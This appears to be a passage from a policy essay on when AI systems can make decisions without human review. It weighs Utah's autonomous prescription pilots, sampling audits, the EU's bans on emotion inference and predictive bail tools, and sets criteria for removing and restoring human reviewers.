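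The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. That demand is reasonable, and Utah's independent evaluation could help meet it. Whether the federal government must also approve the system is unsettled. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

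A physician's name stays on every prescription, including those that no physician has seen, so there is an obvious risk that the physician will be blamed for the AI's mistakes, which Elish calls a "crumple zone". The state reduces this risk by promising in the agreement not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure.

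### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI diagnoses acne and starts treatment. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the service costs from $4.99 a month, and a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In the state office's own description, two physicians approve each prescription in the opening stage, but the final stage requires only monthly sampling of at least 10% of cases. To advance, a pilot must show at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI ignored a hard stop, a rule that blocks treatment.

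Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The pilot began in October 2026, so it is too soon for useful results.

Acne is a sensible place to try this because a mistake usually leads to irritated skin or a few wasted months, and the patient can stop using the cream. The pregnancy rule is the more serious safeguard, but it relies on the patient's answer, as would a physician reading the file. Under Utah's draft definition of meaningful review, both companies would still need a sandbox agreement for their later stages.

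Federal money could push other states the same way. Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026, with comments due by 1 December. Under the draft, Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself, according to Nonalgorithmic. Payment could bring eye tests like IDx-DR to clinics that can't otherwise afford them. But if Medicare paid for AI that works alone but not for a physician's time checking its results, clinics would have a reason to drop the physician before anyone had shown that doing so was safe. Congress could avoid this by limiting payment to systems that pass independent audits.

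### Why someone might still check every case

Checking a sample of issued prescriptions reveals a mistake only after it has reached the patient. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescription renewals a month, and a doctor checks 100 of them at random and recognises every harmful one in that sample. The last column shows what a reviewer would prevent by checking every renewal before it is issued and catching 60% of errors.

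| Renewals that are harmful | Harmful renewals in a month | Chance that the sample includes one | Stopped by a reviewer of every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 99% | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 63% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 0.6 |

Checking a sample of renewals quickly exposes a widespread fault but can miss a rare one for months. A reviewer who checks every renewal protects patients from the first day, but if she also questions 5% of sound renewals, she delays about 50 people a month, some of whom may run out of medicine. Whether missed faults or delays are worse depends on the drug, since going a few days without a blood thinner could matter far more than going without acne cream.

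A person can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for, as Allegheny County's hotline workers did when a software fault produced wrong scores. They had heard the caller themselves, and full review is most worthwhile when reviewers have this kind of first-hand information. A physician who sees only the chatbot's summary is much less able to notice such problems.

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, supports the Utah board and fears that review will become "episodic rather than continuous". It also warns that physicians under pressure to work fast may approve the AI's conclusions without checking them. This weakens the case for a compulsory signature, because a physician who approves everything does not protect patients. Public Citizen therefore asks for records of when clinicians intervene, which would at least show whether a company's reviewers ever disagree with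 the AI.

### Decisions that should not use a tool at all

Human review can't make some uses of AI acceptable. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, even if a teacher checks every result. A teacher can't tell from a label such as "bored" what the pupil felt, so her review would make a doubtful inference look credible. The Act also bans software that relies solely on a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime.

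The argument also applies to bail and parole. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future. Among other things, it objects that these systems predict something easier to measure than what matters, work less well when the population changes, and give people little means to contest the result. Human review does not fix any of these problems. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American group that had promoted risk assessment tools for years, announced that it no longer saw a place for them in fair pretrial reform.

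Opponents of a ban can point out that judges will still make predictions. Without a published score, those predictions are harder to examine, and New York City's judges discriminated by race. A ban makes most sense if a court also narrows the grounds for detention, so that fewer cases depend on a forecast.

### Why bail and parole are different

There is a real case for letting a tool decide bail alone. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their points table, and the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated would come only if the model made the decision. But three differences from medicine weaken that case.

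People disagree about which outcome to measure in pretrial decisions. In most data, a man who missed court because he had no bus fare counts the same as one who fled, and an arrest is not proof of a crime. Even if everyone agreed on the measure, a court couldn't find its needless detentions by auditing files, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. By contrast, cancers diagnosed between screenings eventually reveal what a screening programme missed.

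The tools are also only modestly accurate, and are often wrong about the people they flag. Better models may be more accurate, but much of what decides whether someone returns to court, such as losing a job or a home, happens after the hearing.

A defendant has a right to be heard before he loses his liberty. When the US Supreme Court upheld detention without bail in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it relied partly on the defendant's rights to have a lawyer, testify and question witnesses at a hearing. A hearing is pointless if nothing said there can change the result. Prisoners have a weaker claim to parole, because the US Constitution does not guarantee early release. But Louisiana's TIGER law shows what a state loses when it lets a score decide.

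Courts could still allow some people to be released automatically. Nobody needs a hearing to be released, and the outcomes are visible, so a court can audit them. Kentucky has allowed pretrial staff to release some people with low risk scores and minor charges without calling a judge. Such a rule would spare people a night in jail and leave judges more time for cases in which someone may be detained. Victims and police would still need a way to report an urgent danger before the release.

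### Taking a reviewer away, and putting her back

An institution that wants to remove a reviewer should be able to show five things:

- Independent assessors have compared the AI alone, the AI with review and people alone on ordinary cases, using outcomes or the judgments of experts who had not seen the AI's answer.
- The AI alone does less harm than the other arrangements, after weighting each kind of error.
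- The number of cases is large enough to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious errors, for each main group of patients as well as overall.
- Mistakes come to light soon enough for someone to put them right.
- The person affected can reach a human with the power to change the result.

IDx-DR comes fairly close to meeting the standard, although its main trial did not test a specialist's review of the AI's output. Doctronic's published results don't meet it yet. Practice quizzes could meet it easily, because a teacher can correct a wrong mark the next day, but marks that determine a final exam grade need far more evidence. A tool that recommends detention can't meet the standard, because half of its mistakes are never discovered.

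An institution should decide what would bring the reviewer back before it removes her, or it will be tempted to explain each problem away. Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous system and restores physician review of every case. To catch problems before someone is injured, a model update, a new group of patients or a marked rise in errors in the audited sample should have the same effect until someone has checked the system again.

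This works only if reviewers are still available. If a company issues 1,000 prescription renewals a day and a physician needs three minutes to review each, returning to full review would take 50 hours of physicians' time a day. A company that no longer has those physicians would have to stop the service, and its patients would need another way to get their medicine.
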